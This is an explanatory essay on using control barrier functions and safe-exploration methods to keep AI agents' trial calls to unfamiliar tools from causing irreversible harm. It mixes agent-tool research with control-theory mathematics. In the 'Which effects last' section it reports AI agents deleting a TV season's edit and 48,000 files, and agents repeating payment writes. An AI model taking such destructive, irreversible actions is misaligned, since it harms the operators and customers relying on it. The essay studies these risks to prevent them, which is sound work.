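# Control barrier functions and trial tool calls: can an agent test unfamiliar tools without causing irreversible harm?

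## Why agents make trial calls, and what a trial call can damage

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses a tool call and reads the result. Through tools, an agent can search files, send messages and spend money. Agents now often encounter tools they have never used, and a common way to find out what such a tool does is to call it. Control engineers face a similar problem with robots, because a robot that learns to move by moving can break something before it has learned. One of their solutions is the control barrier function, a mathematical condition on a machine's actions that keeps the machine within a set of safe states, in some versions even while its controller is still learning. Whether this or any other method can prevent harm from trial tool calls depends on what happens when an agent tries a tool, and on which of the effects someone can later repair.

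### How a tool call runs

A language model without tools produces only text. It suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one by one, as Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*.

Tool calls take the user out of that chain. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) divides a tool into four parts: a name, documentation, an optional list of parameters, and an executable function. The model receives the first three as text. To use the tool, it writes a tool call, a short structured passage that contains the tool's name and a value for each parameter. Outside software runs the function with those values and appends the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer text and may make another call or give a final answer.

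In this arrangement the model does not see the function's code. Before the first call, it can judge the tool's effects only from a written description and what it knows about similar tools. After the call it also has the returned text, which may not mention everything the function changed.

Developers used to connect each tool to an application separately, which gave them an occasion to test it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, replaces those one-off connections with a common standard. Under MCP, an AI application uses a client to communicate with separate servers, each of which offers tools (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *MCP-Universe*). The client sends a tools/list request to list a server's tools and a tools/call request to use one. An example on the protocol's official blog shows a call to a tool named "search" with one argument, the word "otters"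 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The set of tools can change while an agent is working. In the November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a server declares whether it will notify clients when its tool list changes. The July 2026 version, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", so the model chooses which tool to call. The 2025 version recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it does not mandate any particular way of involving the user. A person reviewing a call to a new tool may have no better description of it than the model has.

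Tool descriptions are often poor. Hallinan and colleagues point to older company systems that depend on unwritten knowledge, and to open MCP marketplaces with inconsistent documentation. They distinguish these cases, where a good description is possible but missing, from tools such as search engines, whose behaviour is too complicated for even their creators to describe fully.

### Learning a tool by calling it

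A trial call is a tool call that an agent makes to find out how a tool behaves before using it for the task. The reasons are usually mundane. Luo and colleagues found that models asking a Yahoo Finance server for a stock price often gave the same start and end date, which the tool rejects. In an example from *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026), an agent passes a file name to a tool that expects a handle, an identifier the agent can get only by opening the file. A single harmless error from a trial call can be enough to correct either mistake.

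*Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaster, a method that trains models to make trial calls before carrying out a task. In the trial phase, the model forms a hypothesis about a tool, such as what a parameter accepts, then makes a call to test it and reads the resulting observation. The model decides how many trials to make. In the execution phase, it carries out the task with those observations in its context and revises its approach when a call fails.

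In one worked case, a model must find how many more letters Lori Lyons's first name has than that of Frances Freeling Broderip's sibling. The model first calls a tool named extract_first_name on "Lori Lyons", explicitly to see how it works, and gets "Lori". After a second trial, it looks up the sibling, Tom Hood, extracts "Tom", counts the letters and answers one. A model trained with a rival method skips the trials, invents a parameter that the lookup tool doesn't have, and eventually gives up. The successful model had not tested the lookup tool beforehand either, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

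To train the habit, the researchers had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, solve tasks under a prompt that required an exploration phase. They kept only the runs that solved the task and showed planning, exploration and self-correction. They then trained smaller models to imitate such runs, using 1,500 queries, before training them with reinforcement learning on 800 queries. The reward covered only following the required format and giving a correct final answer, so it did not penalize trial calls that made unwanted changes.

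On StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool-use tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 43.4% before training and 66.4% after it, ahead of GPT-4o at 60.2%. The same model still reached 61.5% when trained on examples without the trial-and-execution pattern, so about five of the 23 points gained came from the pattern and the rest from training in general. On ToolHop, a separate benchmark, the pattern helped more on problems that needed unfamiliar tools. The trained model also made more calls, averaging 5.8 per task compared with 2.7 before training.

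Gao and colleagues also warn that when tools have side effects such as modifying data, the model's "autonomous tendency to explore unknown tool behaviors" may make deployment unsafe. They recommend strict guardrails or a sandbox, which is an isolated copy or imitation of the environment. Their benchmarks offer little chance to observe the problem because the sample tasks are mostly lookups, where a bad trial wastes little more than time. The tasks include checking an email address, converting a deadline to another time zone, and finding an image for a film series.

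Trying the tools first does not always improve task success. Luo and colleagues built 231 tasks on 11 real MCP servers and, in one experiment, let models use the tools freely before starting the task. GPT-4.1's success rate in browser automation rose by 7.7 percentage points to 30.8%, and Claude 4.0 Sonnet's in financial analysis rose by 7.5 points to 62.5%. Each domain had about forty tasks, so each gain amounts to three tasks. Claude's success rate fell in browser automation, and GPT-4.1's did not change in financial analysis.

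Those are models from 2025, and part of the explanation may be how well a model explores. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let several models explore three simulated text worlds for up to 100 steps without a task. They then gave each model's findings to the same small model, which attempted the tasks. Findings from Claude Opus 4.5 raised its success rate by 8.6 points on average, while findings from the open models lowered it by between 0.7 and 2.2 points. Claude had discovered 89.5% of the places, objects and possible actions on the researchers' checklist, while none of the open models had discovered more than 31%. Exploration therefore seems to help when it is thorough, but thorough exploration also means trying more of the things the tools can do, which could cause more harm on a company's file server than in a simulated kitchen.

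Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept in *ToolCompass* that agents need trial calls for unfamiliar tools, and try to remove only the wasted ones. Their training method groups a model's internal representations of tool calls by function, so that experience with a shop's product search carries over to a music service's song search. They tested it on AppWorld, a set of simulated applications, with tasks that needed tools absent from training. Their agent averaged 12.6 useful trials and 4.1 unproductive ones, compared with 10.5 useful and 12.8 unproductive for an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. A competing method, MatchTIR, which rewards calls that match a known solution, cut useful trials to 4.2 and solved fewer of these tasks than ordinary reinforcement learning. ToolMaster, which Fang and colleagues retrained on newer models for comparison, beat ordinary reinforcement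 learning on these tasks by only 0.7 points.

In these counts, "useful" means that progress was made on the task, whether or not there was harm. Two tools can have similar representations in the model because they perform the same function, even if only one of them also deletes files.

*OpaqueToolsBench* examines how much an agent can learn from calls alone. In one test, the researchers replaced function names with meaningless ones and removed some or all of the documentation. Given the real descriptions but no parameter information, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini at first scored zero because they kept calling the tools without arguments. The agent then made calls over several rounds while an editor model rewrote the documentation from the results. This raised the score to 0.86, compared with 0.95 for perfect documentation. Starting with only the meaningless function names, GPT-5 still reached 0.80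 after an average of 3.4 rounds of revision.

Subtler behaviour was harder to learn. In a chess test with tools that specialised in different phases of the game, GPT-5 picked the best tool 23.5% of the time at first and 40.1% after learning, compared with 64.4% with full documentation. For unseen tools, the editor relies on returned values and error messages, which are good evidence about how to phrase a call but poor evidence about side effects. If a deletion leaves no trace in the returned text, the agent can call the tool many times without learning about the deletion.

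### Which effects last

A side effect is a change that a call makes in the world beyond returning a result, such as moving an appointment rather than just reading the calendar. An irreversible effect is a change that the agent's operator cannot undo with the means available. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, make a similar distinction between "write" tools, whose changes someone can correct later, and "destructive" tools, which delete data, reach other people or move money. They classify tools by consequence rather than mechanism. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients have read it.

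A trial call may fail and change nothing, as with the identical stock dates. It may make a change the agent can undo, such as adding a calendar entry, or it may make a lasting change.

An agent can't tell from an error message which of these has happened, since a connection can drop after the server has carried out the request. Kovalenko and Redchych cite experiments by Li in which frontier agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still under way or the request had arrived twice. If the write is a payment, the second attempt may charge the customer again.

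Whether a change can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. A deleted file, for example, can be restored only if a usable copy exists elsewhere. Some reported losses have been large. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season, destroying months of work. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers a similar allegation against the coding agent Claude Code. Neither incident was clearly a trial call, but a trial call with the same access could do the same damage.

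Suppose an agent has to update a team's archive and finds, on a server it has never used, a tool called sync_folders(source, target). Its only documentation is the sentence "Synchronises the target folder with the source folder." The agent can't tell from this whether the tool only copies files into the target or also deletes files there that are missing from the source.

The agent guesses that the tool copies files, and tests the guess by calling sync_folders("reports", "archive"). If it has misspelt a folder name, the tool returns an error and leaves both folders unchanged. If the tool copies, the archive gains some files, which the agent can delete as long as they have not overwritten anything. If the tool mirrors, it deletes from the archive every old report that the team had already cleared out of the reports folder, and without a backup the loss is permanent. The tool could return "Sync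 complete" in either case. Listing the archive before and after the call would reveal the missing files, but too late to prevent their deletion.

A more careful agent would test sync_folders on two scratch folders containing a few dummy files. That is sensible if the tool affects only the folders named in the call, but a tool that sends messages or charges a card may have no harmless target. ToolMaster's training does not require such care, because the filter for its training examples accepts exploration with the user's actual input.

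ToolMaster's trials, exploration phases and rewritten documentation all rely on calls that have already run. Before the first call, the agent can guess what a tool will do from its similarity to known tools, but even a good guess may not be enough when a folder has no other copy. What could guarantee, before anyone has seen the tool run, that the first call to sync_folders does no lasting harm?

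## How a control barrier function keeps a system inside a safe set

For some machines, control engineers can guarantee before a movement begins that it will not end in a collision. A separate component checks every action from the controller and changes the dangerous ones. In many such systems, this check uses a control barrier function.

### States, actions and sets that a system never leaves

The state of a system, written x, consists of the facts that determine what an action will do next. For a car on a straight road these are its position and speed. The action, u, is whatever the controller chooses, such as the force on the wheels, and the dynamics are the rule by which state and action together determine how the state changes. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, an overview of the field, assume dynamics of the form

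dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f(x) is the change without any action, and g(x) is the effect of each unit of the action u. Doubling u doubles its contribution to the change, which makes the later calculations easy.

A function h describes the safe set by giving each state a safety margin, a number that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. A first attempt at h is the distance between them minus 30, which gives 15 when they are 45 metres apart.

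A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. Whether a set is forward invariant depends on the controller as well as the machine, since the same car may stay on the road with one driver but leave it with another.

The mathematics goes back to 1942, when Mitio Nagumo of the Imperial University of Osaka studied when the solutions of a differential equation remain in a given set. His paper was in German, and Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, made it available in English. One of his theorems concerns a set where some function is zero or negative. If the function is decreasing at every point where it equals zero, no solution that starts in the set can leave. Engineers now reverse the sign and write the condition as

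dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0

The state can leave the safe set only by crossing its boundary, where h would fall below zero. In this form, the condition is necessary and sufficient for the state to stay inside the set, as long as h is smooth and its slope is not zero on the boundary.

The requirement that h have a nonzero slope at the boundary is easy to overlook. Suppose a wall stands at x = 10 and a designer chooses h = (10 − x)³, which is positive on the correct side of the wall. Its rate of change is −3(10 − x)² times the speed. At the wall this is zero at any speed, so a car driving straight through would satisfy the condition there. The simpler h = 10 − x doesn't have this problem.

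### The barrier condition

Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary, so a controller built directly on it can do anything until h reaches zero, and then has to change its action abruptly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) note in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that such controllers may chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth. Requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere would remove the jump, but then the margin could never shrink, so a car a kilometre from a wall could not drive towards it.

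Their own condition allows the margin to shrink, but more and more slowly as the boundary gets closer:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

The designer chooses α, a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the safe set, α(h) is large, so h may fall quickly. On the boundary, α(h) is zero and the condition is the same as Nagumo's. With the common choice α(h) = ch, where c is a positive constant, the margin at time t is at least h(0)e^(−ct), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

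The condition also helps if a gust of wind or a measurement error pushes the system out of the safe set. h is negative outside the set, so −α(h) is positive and h has to rise, which brings the system back towards the set.

A function h is a control barrier function if, for some such α, every state in the safe set has at least one available action that satisfies the condition. Any controller that always picks such an action, and whose choices don't jump as the state changes, keeps the system in the set. Ames and colleagues also show the converse for closed and bounded sets where h is smooth and has nonzero slope on the boundary. If some controller can keep the system inside such a set, then h satisfies the condition for some α.

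### Changing an action as little as possible

A safety filter receives a proposed action and looks for the closest one that satisfies the condition:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² over the available actions u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a quadratic program, which means it minimises a quadratic quantity subject to linear constraints. The constraint here is linear because the action u enters the dynamics linearly, which makes dh/dt a straight-line function of u. Computers solve such problems quickly. Ames and colleagues cite controllers based on quadratic programs that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

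If the proposed action satisfies the condition, the closest acceptable action is the proposal itself, and the filter passes it unchanged. The filter does not depend on how the controller chose the action. Hobbs and colleagues count this as a main advantage, since engineers can replace or retrain the controller without verifying the safety mechanism again.

Take a vehicle at position x, in metres, that can set its speed u directly. There is a wall at 10, so let h = 10 − x, and choose α(h) = 2h. The margin shrinks at exactly the vehicle's speed, so dh/dt = −u. The condition becomes −u ≥ −2(10 − x), or

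u ≤ 2(10 − x)

At x = 9 the highest permitted speed is 2 metres per second. If the controller proposes 5, the filter cuts it to 2, the nearest permitted value. The table gives the result at other positions.

| Position x | Margin h | Highest permitted speed | Filter's output when the controller proposes 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
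| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the controller keeps proposing 5 metres per second from x = 9, the vehicle reaches about 9.86 after one second and 9.98 after two, and never touches the wall. The controller can reverse the vehicle from any position short of the wall. If something pushed the vehicle to 10.5, the limit would be −1, so it would have to back away at 1 metre per second or more.

The choice of α determines how early the filter starts to act. With α(h) = h, it starts to slow a vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second when the wall is 5 metres away. With α(h) = 10h, it starts only when the wall is half a metre away. In theory, both keep the vehicle from hitting the wall, but α(h) = h leaves more room for error and makes the vehicle slower.

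### Systems that act in steps

All this assumes that the filter recalculates at every instant. A real computer calculates an action, holds it for a moment and calculates again. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* that the filter therefore checks only the start of each interval. In the wall example, a speed of 2 at x = 9 is fine if the vehicle holds it for a tenth of a second, which takes it to 9.2, but holding it for a full second takes the vehicle to 11.

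Short intervals between recalculations help a great deal but are not always enough. Brunke and colleagues simulated a system modelled on a quadrotor, and it left its safe set even though the filter recalculated a thousand times a second. The system had passed through states where the action has no immediate effect on h, so every action satisfied the condition equally well and the filter let the unsafe proposed action through. One of their remedies is to favour a known safe action near such states.

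Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended the method to systems that move in steps, which is also how an agent acts when it makes one tool call after another. The dynamics now give the next state directly, and the condition compares the margin before and after the step. In the form now common,

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(present state), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

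Each step may use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin. Write h₀ for the margin at the start and h₁, h₂ and so on for the margins after each step. The condition gives h₁ ≥ (1 − γ)h₀ for the first step and h₂ ≥ (1 − γ)h₁ for the second. Since 1 − γ is not negative, substituting the first inequality into the second preserves its direction, so h₂ ≥ (1 − γ)²h₀. After k steps,

h_k ≥ (1 − γ)^k h₀

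If the system starts with a margin of zero or more, the right-hand side never becomes negative, so the system stays in the safe set. With γ = 0.2 and a starting margin of 10, the margin is at least 3.3 after five steps and 1.07 after ten.

When γ = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be safe. A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, by Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), explains that if γ is too small, the machine may be physically unable to slow down as much as the condition requires, and the filter's problem then has no solution. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats the same parameter as a setting that ranges from a permissive check to early intervention.

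The discrete condition also makes safe actions harder to compute. In continuous time, the filter needs only the current rate of change of h, which is linear in the action. In discrete time, it must evaluate h at the next state, and that value can be nonlinear in the action if h is nonlinear. Suppose a robot stands in front of a round pillar. It can safely step to the left or right of the pillar, but the point midway between those two positions is inside the pillar. The set of safe actions is therefore nonconvex, meaning that a straight line between two safe actions can pass through unsafe ones.

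A solver that improves its answer gradually may get stuck on the worse side of the pillar, or fail to find a safe action that exists. Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2025), in *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions*, show that for dynamics linear in the action, this difficulty disappears if h is concave, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points. The function 10 − x is concave, but the distance from a pillar is not. For such obstacles, they draw a straight line between the robot and the obstacle at each step and require the robot to stay on its own side. This makes the problem convex but excludes some safe moves.

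*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Dirckx and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that computes a convex patch of free floor around the robot and keeps every corner of the robot inside it, without describing the obstacles. The method ran ten times a second on a mobile robot's onboard computer. In the paper's comparison, it was up to 91 times faster than a method that handles each obstacle separately. If only a few actions exist, a program can also test them one by one, or engineers can list the permitted actions for each state in advance. Such a list is called a shield.

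### Why a constraint is not yet a barrier

The vehicle in the wall example could change its speed instantly, but the driver of a real car controls acceleration, and brakes have limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It satisfies the constraint "do not touch the wall", but no available action can prevent the crash. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a robotics dissertation, whether a robot can still avoid a collision depends on its state, its dynamics and the limits of its motors and brakes, so knowing the distance to the obstacle is not enough.

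Suppose the vehicle can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. At speed v it needs v²/2 metres to stop. The function h = 10 − x is now only a constraint, because its rate of change is −v and braking doesn't alter v at once. A barrier also has to subtract the stopping distance. While the vehicle is moving towards the wall,

h = 10 − x − v²/2

At x = 9, the highest safe speed is the square root of 2, about 1.4 metres per second. The earlier filter allowed 2 metres per second there, but a vehicle with real brakes would need 2 metres to stop from that speed and has only 1 metre left.

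The new function satisfies the barrier condition. If a is the acceleration, then dh/dt = −v(1 + a), and full braking (a = −1) makes this zero. So the vehicle can keep the margin from shrinking in every state of the safe set, including on the boundary, by braking fully while it is moving and staying still once it has stopped.

Ames and colleagues met the same problem when they designed a cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. Their first version required a gap in metres of at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second and assumed unlimited force at the wheels. In simulation, the car kept its distance but exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration. They then derived barriers that account for limited braking. To keep a car in its lane, they subtracted a sideways stopping distance from the remaining space, as in the formula above.

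More complicated machines seldom have a formula for h. One general approach starts from a backup manoeuvre, such as braking hard or swerving. For each state, h is the smallest margin the machine would have if it began the manoeuvre immediately and kept going. For the vehicle above, this gives exactly 10 − x − v²/2, because the margin is smallest where the vehicle stops. A computer can estimate h by simulating the manoeuvre.

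A single backup manoeuvre often covers only some of the states that are safe. In *SafeSpace*, Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) combine the sets covered by several manoeuvres. This works because a system that can remain within each set can also remain within their union. In simulated spacecraft with weak controls, this greatly enlarged the region in which the craft could operate. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes the largest possible safe set, but one solution can take seconds to minutes even for a robot with only a few state variables, which is too slow if the surroundings keep changing.

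### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee depends on a measurable state, a valid h, a safe action that is always available, and dynamics known well enough to predict the next state.

The filter calculates h from the state x, so x must be measurable. Zeng and colleagues assume that a full measurement or estimate of the state is available at every step. A car without a working speedometer can't calculate its stopping distance, even with a good barrier function. The problem is harder for a robot exploring a building, because its sensors detect only part of the surroundings and each newly discovered obstacle changes the safe set.

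A valid h is positive only in states from which the system can stay safe. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies finding such a function when actions are limited as the main challenge, and using it as the easier part. The function also has to cover every kind of harm that matters. A filter designed to avoid the wall won't stop the vehicle from hitting a cyclist if h doesn't account for cyclists.

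The safe action depends on the machine. A ground vehicle can stop and stay where it is, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't, so engineers may use a circling path as its backup. For a spacecraft, they may use a safe orbit. The action must also begin in time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system switched to a backup manoeuvre, levelling the wings and pulling up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same manoeuvre might have failed if it had begun a few seconds later.

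Finally, the filter uses the dynamics to predict how each action will change h. If the real machine behaves very differently, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the vehicle is at x = 9 and approaches the wall at 1.2 metres per second. With good brakes it needs 0.72 metres to stop, so h is 0.28. On ice that halves its braking power, it needs 1.44 metres and hits the wall, although the filter calculated a positive margin. Engineers can allow for this by requiring the condition to hold for every braking power within some range, but they have to know the range, which is difficult for a machine that has barely been operated.

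## Staying safe while the dynamics are still being learned

A barrier function tolerates small, unplanned errors in the dynamics because its condition drives the system back whenever it strays outside the safe set. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) showed in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* that under a small enough disturbance the system stays in, or returns to, a slightly larger set, which grows with the disturbance. If the safe set ends at a wall, the larger set extends into the wall, so a vehicle could still crash. Engineers who expect errors therefore build an allowance for them into the condition.

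### An allowance for errors in the dynamics

In the discrete condition, the allowance is a number c that the filter subtracts from the predicted safety margin:

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ) h(present state)

This is the form used by Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*. They define the barrier loss as the amount by which the real margin after a step falls short of the prediction. If the loss is no greater than c, then

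h(real next state) ≥ h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ) h(present state)

so the real system satisfies the ordinary condition, although the filter never had the true dynamics.

Suppose a vehicle moves in steps, stands 1 metre from a wall, and has γ = 0.5. With perfect dynamics it may advance 0.5 metres. If it can overshoot by up to 0.2 metres, the engineer sets the allowance c = 0.2 and the filter permits an advance of 0.3 metres. Even with the worst overshoot, the vehicle then moves 0.5 metres and keeps half its margin. The allowance also reduces the space the vehicle can use. At 0.4 metres from the wall the filter permits no advance, and any closer than that the vehicle must retreat. A vehicle without a reverse gear would have no permitted action there, so an allowance that is too large can be as much of a problem as one that is too small.

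Trakas and colleagues begin with a large allowance, which they assume is valid everywhere, and use data to justify smaller ones. For each smaller candidate, the controller keeps a score that starts at 1. In their example, the controller multiplies the score by 1.05 after each step in which the loss stays within the candidate, and by 0.55 after each step in which it doesn't. The controller may adopt the candidate once the score reaches 20. If the loss had a 10% or greater chance of exceeding the candidate at every step, the score would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

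Sixty-two clean steps in a row are enough to rule out a 10% chance of exceedance, and each exceedance adds about twelve more. With the same update rule, ruling out a 1% chance would take 601 clean steps. Because the result describes past steps, the engineer can rely on it for the next step only with a limit on how much the risk can have grown since, for example because the vehicle has driven from concrete onto gravel.

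Engineers often know the form of the dynamics and lack only the values of a few parameters. An adaptive barrier then keeps the set of all values consistent with the observations so far, and protects against the worst of them. For example, the earlier vehicle's brakes might deliver anything from 0.5 to 1 metre per second squared. One metre from the wall, the filter must use the 0.5 figure, which limits the speed to 1 metre per second. If a hard stop far from the wall shows that the brakes deliver at least 0.8, the limit at one metre rises to about 1.26 metres per second.

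In *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate*, Liu, Alan and colleagues (2025) prove that a filter of this kind keeps the system safe as long as the set contains the true value from the beginning, even if the estimate never converges on it. They simulated a car that had to keep a gap of at least 1.8 times its speed. The controller was not given the car's air resistance, and was given only a range for the speed of the car ahead, 20 to 32 metres per second. It aimed for 30 metres per second while the car ahead was doing 22. The controller broke the gap rule without a filter but kept to it with the adaptive one. A filter that always assumed the worst case also kept the gap, but it reacted later and braked harder from about the seventh second. Learning made the driving smoother in this simulation, but safety still depended on the bounds that the researchers supplied at the start.

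### A learning experiment

Sometimes even the form of the error is unknown. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) estimate the error with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a prediction for each state and a measure of its uncertainty, σ. The uncertainty is small near states where the controller has collected data and large far from them. Their filter corrects the predicted next state by the estimated error, then subtracts a multiple of σ from the margin (2σ for about 95% confidence). The amount subtracted varies from state to state and shrinks as the controller collects more data.

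The experiment ran two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, with and without the filter. Both improve a controller by trial and error. The first task was to keep a simulated pendulum within 1 radian of upright, and the filter's initial model of the dynamics overstated both the pendulum's mass and its length by 40%. The pendulum never left the permitted range during training with the filter, but it went far outside under both algorithms without it. In the first round of training, the filtered pendulum stayed at the edge of the range, because the untrained controller kept pushing it outwards and the filter corrected the controller only as much as was needed to keep the pendulum within range. By the last round, the filter no longer intervened.

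The second task was to drive the fourth car in a line of five, with a crude description of the car's own dynamics and inaccurate predictions of the neighbouring drivers. The filter enforced a minimum gap of 2 metres. Every run with the filter kept that gap, even though DDPG never learned to drive well in either version. Almost every run without the filter included a collision, even late in training.

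The pendulum test went beyond the theory in one respect. Cheng and colleagues prove safety when the unknown error depends only on the state and the effect of each unit of action is known. But the pendulum's mass and length also determine how strongly it responds to torque, and the wrong values understate that response by a factor of about 2.7. The filter still worked, which is encouraging, although the proof doesn't cover this case. The researchers also note that someone must supply a valid h. Without one, the filter may at times be unable to prevent a violation and can only keep it as small as possible.

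Both tasks were simulations. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a similar approach on hardware, a 38-gram quadrotor flying a figure of eight around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. A neural network learned the difference between the assumed and the actual dynamics during the flight, with no training beforehand. The system retrained the network twice a second, recalculated a bound on its error ten times a second and filtered the controls a hundred times a second. The quadrotor flew cautiously while the bound was wide and less cautiously as data came in, and it kept its distance from the obstacles. The safety guarantee holds with a chosen probability, provided the true dynamics vary smoothly.

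### Exploring only where there is a way back

Some systems have no quantity like distance that shrinks gradually before something goes wrong. A finite Markov decision process is a more general description that lists the states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every possible next state after each action. Most algorithms for exploring such a process favor states they have seldom visited. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) explains that the guarantees for these algorithms assume every state can eventually be reached from every other, so that any mistake can be undone. This assumption fails for a helicopter, because a crash can't be undone.

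Moldovan and Abbeel define safety in terms of the missing property. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An exploration policy is safe at the 98% level, for example, if some return policy would bring the robot home with at least 98% probability after an operator recalled it at a random moment. This probability accounts for both chance events and the robot's uncertainty about the true dynamics.

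Some simpler definitions of safety don't work. A list of safe states and actions leaves out how often the robot uses them. An action with a 1% risk of stranding the robot leaves a 99% chance of return if taken once, but only 37% if taken a hundred times. It is also not enough for a way home to exist in each world the robot considers possible, because the robot doesn't know which world it is in. Suppose the way home is to the left in one world and straight ahead in another, and a wrong turn is fatal. If the two worlds are equally likely, the robot has a 50% chance of getting home whichever way it goes.

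The last approach would plan with the average of the possible dynamics. Suppose a door either always opens or never opens, with equal probability. On average it opens half the time, so the planner would predict that a robot gets through after a few attempts. In fact, the robot has a 50% chance of never getting through, however many times it tries.

Deciding whether a policy with the required safety level exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The algorithm therefore works with a lower bound on the probability of return. At each step, it updates its beliefs from what the robot has observed. It then finds the best return policy using average dynamics, with a penalty wherever the outcome of an action is uncertain. This penalty removes the false confidence about the door. Next, the algorithm chooses the exploration policy that is expected to yield the most new information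 while keeping the lower bound at the required level. The robot takes one action, and the algorithm repeats the calculation.

The researchers tested the algorithm in simulation on a map of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. Their rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees, so it could enter many places that it couldn't leave. It had 15,000 steps, and the researchers measured how far its uncertainty about the terrain fell.

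| Required chance of return | Fall in uncertainty (entropy of the height map) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A planner with a 98% requirement that used average dynamics without the penalty did just as badly. With a 100% requirement, the rover could not explore. Moderate caution improved exploration here, although lowering the requirement from 98% to 70% yielded nearly five times as much information.

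The rover could also measure heights from a distance, and the researchers gave it the rule for working out which movements were possible from those heights. So before it went down a slope, it could often tell that the slope was too steep to climb back up.

### Growing a known safe set

A robot that can measure safety only at its current location has to infer how safe the next location is from the places it has already visited. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause make this possible in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) by assuming that safety is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed amount L per unit of distance.

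Suppose a robot measures the safety of its present state as 0.8, on a scale where anything from 0 up is safe, and L is 0.5. One unit away, safety is at least

0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3

so the robot may go there although it has never been. Two units away the guarantee is only −0.2, so that state is off limits for now, even if it is in fact perfectly safe. The guarantee runs out at 1.6 units. If the robot moves one unit and measures 0.7, it can vouch for states up to 1.4 units further on, or 2.4 from where it began. If it measures 0.3, the lowest value the rule allows, it gains nothing in that direction. Noise in the measurement reduces the reach. A reading of 0.8 that could be wrong by 0.1 counts as 0.7 and guarantees only 0.2 one unit away.

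The guarantee holds only if L is at least the true maximum rate at which safety changes. If that rate is 1 per unit, the state one unit away may have a safety value of −0.2, and the robot would enter it relying on a guarantee of 0.3.

The algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from a seed set of states that the designers know to be safe, then repeats these steps:

1. Use a Gaussian process to calculate a lower bound on the safety of each state in the known set, and apply the Lipschitz rule to find further states that must be safe.
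2. Keep only the states that the robot can reach from the known set in one step, and from which it can return through states already classified as safe.
3. Among these, find the states where a good measurement could enlarge the set, and go to the most uncertain one by the shortest safe path.
4. Measure the safety there and update the estimates.

The robot stops exploring when no remaining measurement would be informative enough. The main theorem states that, with a probability the designers choose, the robot never enters an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, has explored everything it could safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy. The theorem assumes that the designers know where every action leads, with no randomness, and that only the safety of the states is unknown.

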